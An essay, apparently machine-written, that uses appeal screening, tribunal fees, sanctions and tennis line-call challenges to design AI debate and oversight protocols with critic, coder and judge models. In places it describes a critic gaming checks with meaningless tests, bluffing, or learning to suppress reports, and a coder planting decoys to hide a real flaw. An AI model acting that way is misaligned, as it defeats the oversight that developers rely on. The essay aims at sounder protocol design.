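Screening is the better choice when the chance of reversal is between 23% and 69%. Below 23%, even a brief look isn't worthwhile, and above 69%, the court would probably go on to a full appeal anyway. Without screening, only appeals with more than a 40% chance of reversal would be worth hearing, so a permission stage can let in some appeals that would otherwise be refused, as well as keep others out.

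Losers have some idea of their chances, so Shavell would let them choose between the two routes, though no legal system in the article's survey offers both. They would still appeal too often because they don't pay the full cost. If the appellant pays $40,000 of the $100,000, a direct appeal is worth making with at least a 16% chance of success. A fee of $60,000 would raise that minimum to 40%.

Screening becomes more useful as it gets cheaper relative to the hearing. If screening cost $1,000 in Shavell's example, it would be the best choice for any chance between about 11% and 89%. In code review, a permission stage makes sense if the final reviewers are engineers who have a week for the review and the screener is a single call to a judge model. If the appeal is just another model reading the same transcript, a permission stage makes little sense because screening would take about as much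 compute as the hearing.

### Stricter tests for later appeals

Most civil appeals in England need permission. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 52*, a first appeal must have a real prospect of success, unless there is some other compelling reason to hear it. A second appeal must also raise an important point of principle or practice, with the same exception, and only the Court of Appeal can give permission for it.

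Permission can cover only part of a dispute. The UK Supreme Court's *Permission to Appeal* (2026) lists a case from February in which the justices agreed to hear only two of the grounds. A screener in code review could likewise send the engineers one disputed library call instead of the whole pull request.

Since 2019, the European Union's Court of Justice has filtered appeals in cases that two bodies have already considered, mostly disputes about trade marks and designs. The Court was overburdened, according to a statement on Wired-Gov. These appeals go ahead only if they raise an issue that matters for the unity, consistency or development of EU law. The Court's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* show that it let 9 appeals proceed in 221 decisions from 2021 to 2025, or about 4%, including 2 in 36 decisions in 2025. One of those two was the first contract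 dispute to get through after the EU widened the filter in September 2024, according to Garden Court North's *European Court of Justice allows first ever appeal* (2025).

A 4% grant rate doesn't mean the other decisions were right. Under both the EU filter and the English test for second appeals, permission depends on whether a case matters to the law, so a court can refuse to hear an appeal against a decision that is probably wrong. An AI protocol has no precedents to develop, but permission could similarly depend on whether the mistake would affect other disputes. For example, if the judge has misunderstood how a popular library numbers its versions, the same error could appear in hundreds of code reviews.

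A filter can also cause disputes of its own. In *Dharmeshkumar v SSHCLG* (2026), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether certain planning cases counted as first or second appeals. For 25 years, lawyers and the court had assumed that the stricter test for second appeals applied. The court has now corrected that assumption, according to *Appeals to the High Court under s.289 are not second appeals*, a note from Francis Taylor Building, a group of barristers.

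### When the screener shares the judge's blind spots

Even a fairly good screener stops many appeals that would have succeeded. Shavell imagines screening 165,000 American appeals a year, a quarter of which would succeed at a full hearing. Appeals that pass the screening have a 70% chance of success, and those that fail it would have had a 15% chance. The screening would then pass about 30,000 appeals and stop 135,000. About 20,000 of those stopped would have succeeded, which is almost half of all the appeals that would have succeeded without screening. At the dollar values in the first example, the screening would still be worthwhile, since it would save $10.2 billion in costs and lose reversals worth $5.1 billion.

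Shavell assumes that the screener can predict the result of a full appeal better than the appellant can. This assumption may be wrong if the appellant has a good argument that doesn't fit into a short application, which is also a problem with word limits on critics. It may also be wrong if the screener tends to make the same mistakes as the first judge.

Suppose that in the earlier example, where losers appeal 160 wrong decisions and 80 right ones, the final reviewers are engineers who always find the right answer. An independent screener lets through 80% of the appeals against wrong decisions and 20% of the appeals against right ones. A screener built from the same model as the first judge lets through only 30% of the appeals against wrong decisions, and the same 20% of the appeals against right ones.

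| Screener | Full hearings | Errors corrected | Share of hearings ending in reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 160 | 67% |
| Independent | 144 | 128 | 89% |
| Same model as the judge | 64 | 48 | 75% |

In the last row, 112 wrong decisions never reach the engineers. A developer could easily miss this, because hearings are rare and three-quarters of them end in reversal, more than with no screener. A high reversal rate shows that the appeals heard were strong, but the rejected ones may have been strong too. For the same reason, we can't judge the US Supreme Court's screening by its reversal rate, which Shavell puts at over 70%, compared with about 20% for federal appeals that judges must hear.

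The developer can find out what the screener is missing by sending a random sample of refused appeals to the engineers. In a sample of 25, they would find about 8 wrong decisions with the independent screener and about 16 with the other screener. Sampling matters even more during training, because a critic whose appeals about a certain kind of flaw are always refused will learn to stop reporting it.

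English procedure has a similar weakness, since a losing party can ask for permission to appeal from the judge who has just ruled against it. But if that judge refuses, the party can ask the appeal court. An AI protocol could use a different model for the second request. It could also have the screener decide whether a quick test would settle the dispute, rather than whether the judge was wrong. A model that has misread a function's documentation may still recognise that running the function would give the answer.

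### A fee for every claim

Britain's employment tribunals, which hear claims such as unpaid wages and unfair dismissal, were free to use until July 2013. The government then introduced fees, mainly to shift some of the cost from taxpayers to users, but also to encourage settlements and discourage weak claims. One person paid £390 to take a simple claim to a hearing and £1,200 for a complex one, such as a discrimination claim.

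Claims fell by 66% to 70%, according to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), a trade union's challenge to the fees. The government's review estimated that an improving economy would have reduced claims by individuals by only about 8%.

The claims that people still filed after the fees were introduced were not stronger. A consistently lower share succeeded than before, and the government accepted that it had no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were continuing. The lower success rate doesn't support the idea that the fees kept out mainly bad claims. It also doesn't prove that they kept out good claims in particular, because some strong claims may have settled before anyone filed them.

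A likely reason is that a fixed fee deters small claims more than weak ones. Winners were usually owed the fee on top of their award, but many employers didn't pay. In a government study from just before the fees, only 49% of successful claimants had received the full amount after taking steps to enforce it. Suppose a winner has an even chance of receiving everything or nothing. A claimant who pays £390 to claim £500 then needs an 88% chance of winning to break even, while one who pays £1,200 to claim £13,760, the median race discrimination award in 2015–16, needs a 16% chance.

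The tribunals' records fit this explanation. Among successful race discrimination claims, the share with awards below £3,000 fell from 34% to 8%. The number of simple claims fell more than the number of complex ones, although their fee was only a third as high.

Settlements didn't increase either. Acas, the public conciliation service, settled 33% of claims in the year before the fees. That share fell sharply, then rose to 31% in 2015–16. Some employers seem to have delayed negotiating to see whether the claimant would pay the fee. The government had expected to recover about a third of the tribunals' costs but recovered 13% after waiving fees for some poorer claimants.

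The Supreme Court struck down the fees in July 2017 because they effectively prevented access to justice. Some households could pay only by giving up ordinary spending, such as on clothes, for one to three and a half months. Many small claims were no longer worth bringing, even for people who could afford the fees. The court added that the government had failed to consider how the public benefits when people enforce their rights. Ford writes in *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law* that the ruling has significant implications for any system that leaves the enforcement of employment or social rights to individual claimants.

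Debate relies on individual challengers in a similar way, since a flaw stays in the code if the critic doesn't object. An AI protocol can easily charge a fee by deducting reward for every challenge. If a successful challenge earns a reward of 1, a fee of 0.2 sets the same 20% threshold as a penalty of 1/4 for failed challenges. But the fee also cuts the net reward for a successful challenge to 0.8, so the critic has less reason to look for flaws. Refunding the fee after a successful challenge, like a deposit, would avoid this.

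A flat fee would also repeat the tribunals' mistake. If the reward for reporting a minor bug is only 0.1, a critic that faces a fee of 0.2 will never report one, even if it is certain the bug is real. The developer could avoid this by making the fee a fixed share of the possible reward. But Shavell's argument for fees supports a flat fee, because a hearing about a minor bug may take as much of the judge's time as one about a serious bug. If the reward measures the full benefit of fixing the bug, and the judge's time is worth more than that, the critic should not report it. A developer who isn't sure of the benefit should probably keep the fee low.

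### Punishing bad faith

American courts can punish baseless filings under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The 1983 version required lawyers to reasonably investigate the facts and the law before signing a document. If they hadn't, the judge had to impose a sanction, often an order to pay the other side's legal fees. This gave opponents a reason to ask for sanctions, and the resulting disputes over sanctions became known as satellite litigation.

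A 1993 revision made sanctions optional and gave lawyers 21 days to withdraw a disputed document without penalty. It also directed that fines normally go to the court instead of the opponent. Fischbach and Fischbach (2005), in *Rethinking Optimality in Tort Litigation*, cite scholars who called the revised rule "functionally dead", and add that such remedies had only ever deterred obviously meritless claims. They were arguing for a new rule on legal costs, so they had reason to stress this one's failings. A count of sanctions would also miss the documents that lawyers withdrew in time.

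Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure similarly lets a court that finds an appeal frivolous award the winner damages and up to double its costs. The court must first give the appellant notice and a chance to respond, so each sanction requires a second, smaller dispute.

Those smaller disputes can take more of the judge's time than the frivolous appeals. Suppose critics make 1,000 challenges, of which 300 fail and 60 are frivolous. If coders can request sanctions freely, they may do so after all 300 failures. If each request takes a third as long as a hearing, the requests add the equivalent of 100 hearings, while deterring every frivolous challenge would save only 60.

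An AI protocol can avoid most of this by checking what the critic did instead of what it believed. A simple program can check a log of the critic's actions, without a hearing, to see whether the critic ran the disputed function before calling it faulty. The critic may learn to run a meaningless test to satisfy the rule, so the program would also have to check that the test covered the disputed input.

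The developer could also copy the 21-day rule by letting the critic withdraw a challenge after it reads the coder's reply but before the judge gets involved. This would save the judge's time but not the coder's, and letting the critic withdraw without penalty can encourage challenges that are unlikely to succeed.

English courts have a milder sanction that doesn't depend on motive. Certain judges can declare an application for permission to appeal "totally without merit", which can stop the applicant from asking for an oral hearing. The same label applies to requests for permission to challenge a public body's decision. Local Government Lawyer's *Number of judicial review applications at "highest" since 2017, Government data shows* reports that judges gave it to 21 of the first 170 such cases from late 2025 to reach the permission stage. The label takes little extra work because the judge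 is already reading the application.

### A limited number of failed challenges

Professional tennis introduced challenges in 2006. A player who disagreed with a line call could ask for a check by Hawk-Eye, a system that uses several cameras to work out where the ball landed. A successful challenge reversed the call. Players usually had two challenges per set at first, and later three, and they lost one only when a challenge failed.

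Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues (2012), in *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis*, studied about 2,000 challenges from men's tournaments between 2006 and 2008. Players won 38% of them. A player deciding whether to challenge weighs the point against keeping the challenge for later. If the point is worth 1 and the saved challenge is worth *k*, challenging is worthwhile when the chance of success is above *k*/(1 + *k*). The same threshold applies to a critic that is penalized *k* for a failed challenge, but in tennis *k* changes during the match. It is higher when only one challenge remains and falls to zero on the last point of a set.

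Players behaved roughly as this predicts. They made riskier challenges on important points, when they had a challenge to spare, and near the end of a set, so they won a smaller share of those challenges. In the model of Abramitzky and colleagues, the right to challenge raised a player's chance of winning the match by 1.55 percentage points, which was 97% of the gain from perfect use. Players who challenged equally often but ignored the importance of the point would have achieved about 75%. The records covered only challenged calls, so the researchers had to make assumptions about the others. The 97% figure ranged from 89% to almost 100% under different assumptions.

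Tennis players' main mistake was challenging too little, perhaps because a bad challenge is embarrassing. One top-ten player made 7 challenges in 15 tournaments and another made 52, according to the University of Sussex (2008). Tennis Abstract's *How Much Is a Challenge Worth?* reports that men at one Australian Open made fewer than 1.5 challenges each per set, though the rules allowed three unsuccessful ones. Abramitzky and colleagues warn that a player with a high success rate may be challenging only obvious errors. A developer who rates critics by the share of challenges they win would encourage the same caution.

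Electronic systems now make the line calls at many tournaments, so players there no longer challenge them. It is better to run a fast, cheap and accurate check every time than to wait for somebody to ask. A developer with good automatic tests should run them on every pull request and save challenges for questions the tests can't settle.

For those questions, each debater would need a limit on failed challenges and a way to see how many it has left. Successful challenges don't count against the limit, so a critic allowed only two failures could still report ten real flaws. A limit of two challenges in total would leave eight of those flaws in the code.

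Limiting a critic to two failed objections depends on the judge recognising valid ones. Hawk-Eye, which reviews line calls in tennis, had an average error of 3.6 millimetres in laboratory tests, but a judge model may reject valid objections. If it rejects 20% of them, a critic whose first two objections are valid has a 4% chance of losing both. If the flaws are of a kind the judge tends to miss and it rejects 70%, the chance is 49%. After two failures, the critic can't report any other flaws. A coder could also learn to write two pieces of sound code that look faulty, wait for the critic to use up its objections on them, and hide a real flaw elsewhere.

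A critic with challenges left at the end of a pull request has the opposite problem, because it has no reason not to bluff. In the tennis data, players made 37 challenges when they had nothing to save them for, and won 11 (30%). The developer could spread one budget over several pull requests, so that an unused challenge is nearly always worth something later, or add a small penalty for each failed challenge.
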